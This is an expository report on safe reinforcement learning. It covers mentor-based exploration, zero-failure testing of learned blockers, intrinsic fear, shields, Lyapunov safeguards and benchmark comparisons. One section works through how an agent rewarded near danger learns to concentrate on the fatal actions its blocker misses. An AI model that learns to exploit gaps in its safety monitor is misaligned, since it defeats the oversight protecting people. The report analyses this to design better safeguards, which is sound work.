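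The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

This solves the problem of the two doors. The robot starts with two hypotheses, one in which the left door is fatal and one in which the right door is. Each door fails the check under one of them, so the robot delegates to the advisor. The advisor goes through the right door, which it would never do if that door were fatal. The robot can then discard the hypothesis that the right door is fatal and use that door by itself from then on.

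Kosoy proves upper limits on how much reward the agent loses and how often it delegates. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the limit on its average loss per step halves, while the limit on the number of delegations only doubles. But the proof requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. To keep learning, the agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, and if it discards the true one, its check may no longer protect it.

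Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of possible environments, as long as the true one is on it. Their agent takes the most probable environments until their combined probability reaches β, perhaps 99 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It may ask a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always asks if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

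Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, perhaps a fall down the stairs, we can construct a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then never gives reward again. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two, so the twin never loses probability relative to the true environment. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the environments the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Indistinguishable environments make safety impossible for an agent without help in the two-door example, but here they keep a pessimistic agent cautious.

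The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true environment, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, which is a great advantage over a shield or a cost function. On the other hand, the agent avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones, until the mentor brings them about.

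In the long run, this agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove the same of another agent, Mentee, which leaves all exploration to the mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. Neither proof establishes how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent can be computed in practice only if the set of possible environments is very simple.

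### What each guarantee requires

The table compares these results with one another and with the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

| Guarantee | Known safe policy | Knowledge of the environment | Mentor | Resets | Observed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues' shield | no | a model and a written rule | no | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues, zero violation | yes | finite states and actions | no | yes | yes |
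| Liu and colleagues, bounded violation | only its existence and cost | finite states and actions | no | yes | yes |
| Bura and colleagues | yes | finite states and actions | no | yes | yes |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | yes | known limits on how sharply it changes | no | yes | yes |
| Kosoy | no | a finite list that includes the truth | yes | no | no |
| Cohen and Hutter | no | a list, possibly infinite, that includes the truth | yes | no | no |
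| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | no | a computer could simulate it | yes | no | no |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | no | local generalization | yes | no | no |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | no | local generalization | yes | no | no |

Without a safe policy or a usable model, the agent needs a mentor, and it inherits the mentor's faults.

The impossibility results concern the worst case. Real staircases seldom look exactly like loading bays, and a robot whose camera software has learned to recognise stairs already has useful prior knowledge. An agent without any of the guarantees in the table may therefore train for years without an accident. The theorems rule out guaranteeing in advance that it will do so in every environment it might meet.

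The positive results are also far from practical use. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a robot with one measurement would need 10,000 steps to reduce the share to 10 per cent, or about an hour and a half at two decisions a second. With ten measurements it would need 10²² steps, or more than a hundred trillion years. Long before then, the human labour that Saunders and colleagues measured would make the method impractical. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that records collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

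Their agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. One centimetre can separate a robot that is safely on the landing from one whose wheel is over the edge, so an agent that judged similarity by position alone would apply advice for the first situation to the second. The measure has to place the two far apart, which means it must already reflect where the danger is. Plaut and colleagues compare this to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

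## When a learned safeguard can be trusted to take over

Engineers usually want outside help to be temporary. A blocker replaces the supervisor it learned from, a policy trained behind a shield later runs without the shield, and ordinary estimates of danger replace pessimistic ones. In each case, a learned component eventually determines whether a dangerous action goes ahead. Before relying on that component, engineers need to know how often it will allow a dangerous action, and they have only a limited number of examples to judge by.

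### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a blocker misses a share p of dangerous actions. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches n dangerous actions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. A blocker with a higher miss rate would let through at least one of the n at least 95 per cent of the time. So if a blocker has caught all n, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most about 3/n of dangerous actions.

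Saunders and colleagues had 120 examples of catastrophic proposals for their Pong blocker. Even if they had tested it on all 120, a perfect score would have been consistent with a miss rate of 2.5 per cent. If they had tested it on 24 and used the rest for training, a perfect score would have been consistent with a miss rate of about 12 per cent. The blocker turned out to be much better than that, but no test of this size could have shown it.

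Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the general formula. To show with confidence c that the miss rate is below p, the blocker must catch

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

dangerous actions without a miss. For a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 attempted catastrophes. The table shows how long a person would have to watch to collect them, at the 0.8 seconds per decision that Saunders and colleagues measured.

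| Dangerous proposals, none missed | Miss rate still possible | Watching time if 1 proposal in 166 is dangerous | Watching time if 1 in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 4.4 hours | 110 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 15 months | 760 years |

A simulator could supply the examples faster, but the result would then apply to the simulator.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If the delivery robot makes two decisions a second and one in 166 is dangerous, a blocker that misses 2.5 per cent of dangerous actions lets through about one an hour. If only one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, the same blocker lets one through about every 23 days.

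A blocker can also look more reliable if engineers choose its threshold after the test instead of before. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn of this problem in their study of software that estimates customers' ages in shops. They set the threshold just high enough to stop every minor in the test, then counted how many adults it stopped by mistake. In a simulation with 60 minors, a threshold of 23.4 years was enough. In a separate sample of 600, one minor's estimated age was about 27, so the earlier threshold would have let that minor through. An engineer who has relaxed a blocker until the agent can learn should therefore test the final setting on new examples.

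Those examples must also be independent. A hundred successive camera frames of the robot rolling towards the same staircase are closer to one test than to a hundred.

Some rules base their safety margin on how much the measurements vary, which fails when the measurements are all the same. If a robot has made 100 trips without falling, the variation is zero, but it might still fall on as many as 3 per cent of trips. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid test needs an extra margin that remains even when there is no variation.

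A low overall miss rate can also hide a kind of danger that never came up in the test. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) bounds how common something can be if it has not appeared in any of n samples. If there are M possible kinds, with confidence 1 − α, each unseen kind has a probability of at most about ln(M/α)/n. With 1,000 kinds of danger and 10,000 trips, a kind the robot has never met could still come up about once in every thousand trips. Colombi and colleagues also prove that if the number of kinds has no known limit, the number of samples alone gives no useful bound.

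### When the agent searches for gaps

All of these bounds assume that the agent's future proposals will resemble the ones in the test. An agent in training keeps changing its policy, so the test goes out of date, and this happens fastest when getting past the safeguard brings reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of fatal action and the blocker recognises all but ten. If an untrained agent proposes a fatal action once in every 1,000 steps, the blocker will miss one only once in every 100,000 steps. A test on 100 random fatal actions would have a 37 per cent chance of including none of the ten kinds that the blocker misses.

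Suppose that fatal actions earn extra points, as dying did in Road Runner, and that each success doubles the probability of the action that succeeded. Each kind of fatal action starts with a probability of one in a million per step. The first success comes after about 100,000 steps and raises that action's probability to two in a million. The second takes about 500,000 more steps, the third 250,000, and so on. After 19 successes, a little over a million steps into training, the agent chooses the action about half the time. The blocker still recognises 990 kinds out of 1,000, but it misses nearly every fatal action the agent now proposes.

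Real learning algorithms don't exactly double probabilities, but they do make rewarded actions more likely. The accident itself is seldom rewarded. More often the reward lies close to the danger, as when the delivery robot earns points for speed and the quickest route runs beside the stairs. Any approach to the stairs that the blocker misses will then earn more reward than the approaches it stops. If danger brings no reward, the agent has no reason to favour the approaches the blocker misses, and the test result should stay useful for longer.

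### Forgetting the danger

The Pong agent kept forgetting a danger that its blocker had stopped it from encountering. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how such forgetting happens and proposes a remedy.

In a simple invented game, a player walks left or right on a hill. The player earns more reward per step higher up the hill, but falls off after going too far. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. It soon learned to turn back before the edge, but later in training it began walking uphill from every position and fell again.

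This happens because the network learns from recent experience, stored in a *replay buffer*. Once the agent avoids the edge, old falls drop out of the buffer, and nothing in the training data keeps the estimates near the edge low. If the delivery robot makes two decisions a second, a buffer of a million steps holds less than six days of experience. A huge penalty for falling doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the fall. Keeping every past experience only slows the process, since the falls become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stored its estimates in a table would not have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

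Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, gives the job of remembering to a separate classifier. After each catastrophe, the algorithm saves the last few states before it in a permanent danger buffer, and earlier states from the same episode in a safe buffer. The classifier learns from equal numbers of both, so catastrophes remain half of its training data however rare they become. Its output F(s′) is the estimated probability that the next state s′ will soon lead to catastrophe. The agent's estimate for an action then moves towards

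r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next action, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN brought no such improvement. The classifier also had to warn early enough for the agent to recover. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, reacting only in the last five moves before failure was too late, so the researchers extended the danger period to 20 moves. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored more. They also died less in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest, perhaps because some deaths there were worth the extra points.

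If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, intrinsic fear with a perfect classifier lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, that is 0.005 per step. But the method penalizes danger without blocking any action, and the classifier learns about a danger only after a catastrophe. Actions that a supervisor blocked could also go into the classifier's training buffer, so that it could learn about dangers without anyone being hurt.

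Learned safeguards can forget too. A blocker or critic that keeps training on recent experience gets fewer examples of danger as the agent improves, so it also needs a permanent store of them.

### A shield that depends on its critic

Some methods put a learned safeguard in control from the start and calculate how much harm its errors could do. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment. The agent has a *risk budget*, the average cost it may still incur. A *backup critic* estimates the lowest cost that could follow each action, and a backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. If the estimated cost of the agent's proposal exceeds its budget, the shield substitutes the backup action just often enough to bring the average cost down to the budget.

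Suppose the delivery robot may spend an average of 2 time steps beside the stairs. It proposes an action that the critic predicts will lead to at least 3 such steps, while the backup action would lead to 1. The shield takes the backup action with probability (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, so the average is 2. A conventional shield would block the proposal every time, which is unnecessarily strict when the limit applies only to an average.

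Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee says nothing once Δ reaches 0.5. An untrained critic could easily be that wrong about some action.

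The critic's error shrinks under certain conditions, including enough exploration if the critic stores its estimates in a table. But if an agent has to try dangerous actions to make its critic accurate, it tries them before the critic is accurate. Engineers also can't measure Δ directly, because the proof needs the worst error anywhere and tests only measure the error on the examples tested.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran the method three times on each of six simulated tasks. On two speed-limit tasks, its cost stayed below the limit throughout, although such tasks are easier at the start because untrained agents move slowly. On two tasks of circling inside a boundary, its cost stayed below the limit only "after a few steps". On two tasks of reaching a goal among hazards, its cost was below the limit on average but not reliably. The researchers suggest that future versions could protect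 early training with a safety margin that depends on the critic's current accuracy.

### Learned Lyapunov shielding

Engineers have long used *Lyapunov functions* to prove that a machine will settle where it should. Such a function, V, gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling, the machine keeps approaching the target. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a neural network to supply V for a robot arm that has to follow a set path. The shield makes the smallest change to the proposed motor force that satisfies

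rate of change of V ≤ −αV.

With α at 0.3 per second, V at least halves every 2.3 seconds. A conventional controller supplies most of the force throughout, and the learned policy adds a limited correction.

The shield uses a learned model of the arm to predict how V will change, so it needs a margin for the model's errors. A margin equal to the model's largest error times the steepest slope of V is large enough. As with the backup critic, the proof depends on the largest error, but training measures an average.

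The margin also increased tracking error. When the arm carried 0.4 kilograms, the version with no margin had 41 per cent less tracking error than the conventional controller, while the version with a fixed margin had 6 per cent more. The best-performing version therefore lacked the protection against model error that the proof requires.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini recognise that a safeguard trained only on states the agent has visited may fail in states that later policies reach. They therefore take half of the training examples from recorded experience, a third at random from all the permitted states, and a sixth from a deliberate search for states where the safeguard does worst. This search helps find gaps before the agent does, but it can't show that none are left. Under their formula for certifying V everywhere, halving the error requires 4,096 times as many samples when ten numbers describe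 the arm's state, and about 137 billion times as many for a larger arm with 35 numbers.

In one test, with no load and ordinary friction, the arm's average tracking error was 22 radians with the safeguard and 0.5 with the conventional controller, even though training had included unloaded arms. The researchers attribute this partly to the shield's formula, which divides by a number that can be close to zero and so can turn a small error into a large force.

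Cirrincione and Fagiolini also found a problem with reusing a learned safeguard. On the larger arm, they continued training from an earlier version under nine conditions, most of them changes to the reward. The safeguard intervened about 70 per cent of the time in every case, compared with 36 per cent in a run that started afresh. It had adapted to the old policy and kept correcting departures from it. They recommend retraining the safeguard from scratch whenever the reward or task changes. But a new safeguard is least reliable at first, so something else has to protect the machine until the safeguard has passed its tests.

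### Testing a blocker before it has authority

A cautious handover begins by running the blocker in parallel with the supervisor. The supervisor still decides, so nobody is hurt by the blocker's mistakes. The computer records what the blocker would have done, and every dangerous proposal the blocker would have allowed counts as a miss. These examples are better evidence than old records because they come from the current agent in the real environment.

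This arrangement doesn't test the blocker against an agent that is searching for its gaps, because the agent can't earn reward from them while the supervisor is stopping the dangerous actions. Engineers can add a second stage in which the blocker makes the decisions but the supervisor keeps watching and can stop anything it lets through. If the supervisor reacts before the agent collects the reward, the agent never learns to use the gap, and the blocker gains a new training example. Engineers can also reward a separate agent in a simulator for causing catastrophes, much as Saunders and colleagues did when they tested their Pong blocker.

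If the blocker misses a dangerous action at either stage, correcting it produces a new blocker, so the count of successes should restart from zero. This requires much more testing, but the old blocker's successes do not measure the new one's reliability.

### Calling the person back

Saunders and colleagues propose several periods of human oversight instead of one, with the person returning when the agent's behaviour starts to change. Engineers could schedule a new period whenever the reward changes, the robot moves to another building, or it starts visiting places that were rare in the test.

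The person does not always have to be ready to act at once. In some environments, the computer could block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a person to judge later. The delivery robot could wait at an unfamiliar doorway until someone had looked at the camera picture, but a car on a motorway could not wait like this. The computer may also miss something new, such as a freshly polished floor in a familiar corridor.

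### Loosening the threshold gradually

Saunders and colleagues relaxed their blocker's threshold step by step until the agent could learn the game. This shows when the blocker is permissive enough to be useful, but not whether it is still safe. A safer rule would require the blocker to pass a new test without failures at each step. With five steps, each tested at 95 per cent confidence, the chance of wrongly passing at least one setting can be as high as about 23 per cent. Testing each at 99 per cent keeps that chance below 5 per cent, but raises the upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free trials from 3/n to about 4.6/n.

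Some learned safeguards instead start weak and get stronger during training. Lipton and colleagues raise the strength of the fear gradually from zero because this makes training more stable. Cirrincione and Fagiolini raise α from 0.1 to 0.5 over 40 episodes, after a warm-up. Both schedules make the safeguard weakest when the agent is least experienced, so they suit a simulator or a machine with other protection. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's program also restores an earlier version of the networks if training goes badly wrong. It did so after the arm's tracking error jumped to 15.7 radians in episode 50, and training recovered within two episodes. On a real arm, restoring the networks would not undo any damage from a collision.

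### Keeping an outer shield

Engineers can also let the learned safeguard make most decisions but keep a simple, fixed shield around it permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues kept their shield on after training, and the conventional force limits in HIL-SERL served a similar purpose. The outer shield can be much cruder than the learned safeguard because it only has to prevent the worst outcomes. It might let the delivery robot block a corridor or scrape a wall, but never let it move fast near the stairs.

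An outer shield behind the blocker greatly reduces the evidence needed for a handover. Suppose the shield stops 99 per cent of the dangerous actions that get past the blocker. The blocker can then miss as many as 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, and only 1 in 100,000 will get past both. Showing that the blocker is this reliable takes about 3,000 examples without a miss, compared with 300,000 if there were no shield.

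The calculation holds only if the outer shield works as well on the dangerous actions the blocker misses as on other dangerous actions. If the two share a camera, glare from a window could make both fail at once, and an agent rewarded for speed could learn to approach the stairs when the sun is out. A pressure strip on the floor would still cut the motors despite the glare, and it should be far enough from the top step for the robot to stop in time.

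## What each remedy prevents and what it costs

An engineer can rarely use every safeguard described so far and has to decide which ones have benefits that justify their drawbacks. Published comparisons can help, but how the safeguards rank often depends on what the researchers count.

### Ways of counting violations

The final policy's average cost leaves out violations during training. Total violations and the cost rate include them, but don't distinguish brief violations from prolonged ones. Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips of 40 time steps and spends eight time steps of each in the strip beside the stairs. On the first trip, it clips the edge of the strip eight times, for one time step each. On the second, it drives along the top stair for eight time steps in a row. Both trips have a cost of 8, although the second was probably more dangerous.

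Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates the two, called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length, which gives 0.025 for the first trip and 0.2 for the second. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over each third of training, though in their experiments they average only the worst tenth of batches.

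The table gives their results for two versions of SAC, a standard algorithm, on a task of circling inside a boundary, averaged over three seeds. One version uses a penalty weight on average cost, and the other limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Measure | Limit on average cost | Limit on worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost per episode (limit 25) | 182.4 | 92.7 |
| Cost rate in training | 0.33 | 0.18 |
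| EMCC, first third | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The second algorithm looks about twice as safe by final cost or cost rate, but it had longer unbroken violations in every part of training. Comparisons between algorithms that collect different numbers of episodes per batch are less reliable, because the maximum of twenty episodes tends to exceed the value for one. The trend within a single algorithm is still informative. EMCC generally fell during training for the algorithms that learn only from their current policy's actions, so their longest violations came early.

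EMCC can also be low for a reckless agent. In one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, an agent learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It broke the limit in its final tests, yet had the lowest EMCC in the later stages because the crossing was short. EMCC therefore suits dangers that grow with exposure better than catastrophes such as a fall down the stairs, which may take a single time step.

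When a violation could be catastrophic, the worst episode matters most. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest violation in 10,000 test episodes per method and the share of episodes with no violation. However, these figures come from one selected saved version of each policy, so they do not cover training. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the time step by which 90 per cent of training violations had occurred. If the delivery robot exceeds its limit by the same amount on each of its first 500 trips and never again, it reaches that point after 450 trips. This measure shows how early the violations came, but not how many there were.

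### Safety Gym and its successors

Many of these comparisons use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks OpenAI released in 2019, or one of its successors. In a typical task, a robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a block while avoiding hazards. Some hazards are solid, but many are patches of floor that the robot can cross, though doing so counts as unsafe. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) added more robots and tasks.

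In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a successor that runs on graphics processors, with a peak speed 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. All their experiments together took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate the older software would have taken close to a year.

The speed makes it practical to repeat each experiment many times. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an average score extended about 90 per cent above and below the average. Three seeds reduced this to 40 per cent and five to 22 per cent. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Rankings from three seeds, including those of Eckel and colleagues, are therefore tentative.

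More seeds cannot make up for what the simulator leaves out. A simulated robot can cross a hazard undamaged, and the simulator detects every violation and resets the robot automatically. In a real building, somebody has to fetch the robot and repair it, and the robot may harm people in ways that nobody included in the cost function. A cost of 1 could stand for a scratch or an injury. Some tasks also fail to test safety. At the easiest level of *CRAX*, even an agent that ignored cost stayed within the cost limit on two of the eight tasks.

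### Several algorithms on the same tasks

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safety algorithms with plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using ten seeds, 500 million time steps and a cost limit of 25. The table shows five of the eight algorithms. A "win" means the highest reward among the algorithms whose final policy met the limit.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Wins, out of 24 | Tasks within the limit |
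|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a penalty weight | adjusts the weight by past cost | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with PID control | also reacts to changes in cost | 1 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% |

P3O had the most wins, but it also exceeded the limit by more than the other algorithms during training on nearly every task where violations occurred. Tomilin and colleagues measured the excess over whole runs at the easiest level for the four safety algorithms in the table. On a task where a humanoid had to obey a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. Every algorithm except FOCOPS broke the limit during training on that task, though all four met it at the end. PID control led to fewer training violations than the ordinary penalty weight wherever either had any, even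 though their final scores were similar.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent behaves better when given an estimate of how close it is to danger. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state, and the policy receives this prediction along with its usual observations. The researchers added the network to four existing algorithms and ran each version with five random seeds. The table shows how often a simulated hand dropped the pen it was learning to turn.

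| Algorithm | Drops, original | Drops, with prediction | Return, original | Return, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO with PID control | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

The prediction reduced pen drops by 20 to 31 per cent and raised the average return in every case. An experiment in a grid world surrounded by water suggests why safety and return can improve together. After early penalties for falling in, an ordinary agent rated every square as almost equally bad and moved back and forth near its starting point. An agent that knew its distance from the water explored more and found the goal. But in the pen task, even the best agent dropped the pen more than 4,600 times. The predictor starts untrained, so it can offer little protection in the first episodes.

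Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms at a limit of zero, using five seeds. In a task where a simple robot had to reach goals among many hazards, SB-TRPO completed 68 per cent of episodes without a violation and had an average reward of 2.4. CPO, which is designed to keep each policy update within the limit, completed 86 per cent safely, but its average reward was −1.5. FOCOPS had an average reward of 6.5, but completed only 34 per cent of episodes safely. These figures come from the end of training, after 20 million time steps. Wagner and colleagues recommend further safeguards when the policy is in use.

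All three comparisons mainly concern ways of learning to obey a constraint. None includes a prior shield or a human supervisor, so they cannot show which of the four remedies is best.

### Human supervision on a driving task

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compares human supervision with penalty weights in a driving simulator. Its method, C-HAC, has two stages. For the first 50,000 time steps, a person watches the car and takes over when necessary. For the next 950,000, the car trains without the person. The policy it learned under supervision serves as a fallback, which drives unless the car is confident enough that its new policy's action is better. The rates below are calculated from the reported totals.

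| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Success in tests | Collisions per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty weight | 1,000,000 | 26,550 | 26.6 | 26% | 0.88 |
| SAC with a penalty weight | 1,000,000 | 8,730 | 8.7 | 62% | 0.64 |
| Human takeover only | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% | 0.31 |
| C-HAC, both stages | 1,000,000 | 176 | 0.2 | 91% | 0.16 |

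C-HAC trained for as long as the penalty-weight methods, so a shorter run does not explain its advantage. The person supplied about 15,000 time steps of driving. When the researchers removed the fallback from the second stage, performance fell by 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent with the full method, and training collisions rose significantly. C-HAC's results come from only three runs, but the differences in collisions are very large.

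*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports about 29 violations in 30,000 training steps with human takeover. That is about one per 1,000 steps, the same rate as in the earlier HACO experiment.

### The four remedies side by side

No study in this report tests all four remedies on the same task, so the table combines evidence from different experiments. It describes what usually happens when engineers use each remedy alone.

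| | Warm start | Prior shield | Conservative start | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior knowledge needed** | examples of danger | a written rule and a model or simulator | a safe policy, or limits on how sharply danger changes; some critics need neither | a person who can recognise danger |
| **Violations in the first episodes** | fewer, seldom none | none if the rule and model are right | few or none with a safe policy, some without | few, if the person can react in time |
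| **Kind of guarantee** | usually none | covers every step, if the model is right | high probability, often only for average cost | only as good as the person |
| **Loss of performance or speed** | small if the old data fit, otherwise too much caution | blocked safe actions and computing time | slow exploration, sometimes none | slower training, limited by attention |
| **Human labour** | collecting and labelling failures beforehand | expert modelling beforehand | little during training | hours of watching, perhaps indefinitely |
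| **Typical failure** | a danger missing from the old data | a harm missing from the rule or model | misplaced confidence or permanent caution | a late reaction or an early handover |

The benefit of a warm start depends heavily on the safeguard. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gave agents a safety policy trained beforehand. Some runs had no mistakes, while the worst had 27 on the cart-pole and 7 in a second environment, because the safety policies differed. On the cart-pole, the agents reached about 70 per cent of their goals, compared with 98 per cent for an agent that ignored safety, because the safety policy kept them away from goals close to failure.

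Prior shields have the best record in the first episodes, and they can achieve it with a modest loss of reward. SAVMPC had no violations and lost at most about 12 per cent of the reward. But a shield prevents only what its rule covers. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shield prevented all hazard violations in two Safety Gym tasks, but the robot kept pressing the wrong buttons.

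Results vary more among methods that start conservatively. SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout training, while the Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded its limit in four of six tasks. A higher starting penalty is a weaker form of caution. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested starting penalty weights of 0 and 4 and reported significant violations with both. Mani and colleagues found that higher starting weights reduced failures but lowered the final return.

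An agent can be cautious without losing much reward or using much computing time if it can extend its known-safe region efficiently. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two cautious methods on a map of Martian terrain. The new method certified 1,979 states as safe, had no violations and earned an average reward of 0.98. The older one certified 674, had one violation and earned 0.57, and it took more than twice as much computing time.

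Human intervention relies least on a formal description of danger, but it takes the most ongoing work. It prevented every catastrophe in two of the three Atari games, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise.

### Combinations that help and combinations that conflict

A shield and a learned penalty work well together because they can prevent different harms. In the Safety Gym experiment with buttons, the researchers trained the agent to reduce both wrong presses and the shield's interventions, and wrong presses fell significantly. The agent still needs the shield, even with the penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that agents trained behind a shield performed as well as or better than others while it was in place. All of them broke the constraints when the researchers removed it, although larger penalties during training reduced the number of violations.

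The size of the penalty also matters when an agent is penalized for needing a fallback policy to take over. Wagener and colleagues found that with larger penalties, a simulated runner learned to be safe sooner but had a lower final return. With a fallback that planned ahead, smaller penalties led to more violations during training.

A warm start can reduce a supervisor's work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a model of cost on old data, then corrects it with a small number of human labels on the agent's current behaviour. The old data reduce the number of labels people must provide, and the new labels address distribution shift. But a warm start makes it harder to train a blocker from scratch, because the agent supplies fewer examples of danger.

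Warm-starting a policy that has never faced a constraint can also backfire. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without a cost limit for half the time steps and then imposed one. This helped a walking robot, but on an arm-reaching task every algorithm except FOCOPS ended up over the limit. Mani and colleagues had better results when they transferred a policy and its danger predictor together from one navigation task to another. Continuing to train the predictor on the new task worked better than freezing it.

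Some learned shields leave the first episodes unprotected. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) began training with its shield off and phased it in over the first 30 episodes of one task. A cruder prior shield could protect the agent during that period.

A shield can also conflict with the learning algorithm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that PPO learned worse when the researchers trained it on a shield's replacement actions as if PPO had chosen them. PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its own policy.

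### Where published results cannot be compared

The same algorithm can produce very different results in different papers. SAC with a penalty weight had 8,730 collisions in a million training steps in the C-HAC comparison, but 1,840 in the HACO comparison, which used the same driving simulator. For PPO with a penalty weight, the figures were 26,550 and 11,640. The papers may have used different traffic or settings. Whatever the reason, one method's total from one paper cannot be compared with another method's total from the other.

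Tuning can reverse a ranking within a single paper. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed how far PPO could alter its policy in one update, a setting unrelated to safety. This raised the rewards of three safety algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. Dawood and colleagues, for example, studied their method's two main settings on the simulated ant, one of the tasks on which they compared it with other methods.

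Their headline result, up to 126 times fewer violations, also depends on the baseline. It comes from comparing one version of their method with PPO under PID control on a walking task. That version had about a third as many violations as the safest baseline on the task, while another version had about twice as many as that baseline. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

Differences in cost limits also make algorithms harder to compare. When Wagner and colleagues raised the rival algorithms' limit from 0 to 15, those algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) set a rival's limit to the average cost of another method in the comparison. This helps compare rewards at similar costs but does not test whether the rival could have met a stricter limit.

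The length of training also affects how safe a method appears. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* trained a rival method for two to five times as many steps as its own and compared total violations, which favours the method with the shorter run. Short runs can also miss late failures. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), one version of a learned shield appeared to become unstable when the researchers extended training to 10 million frames.

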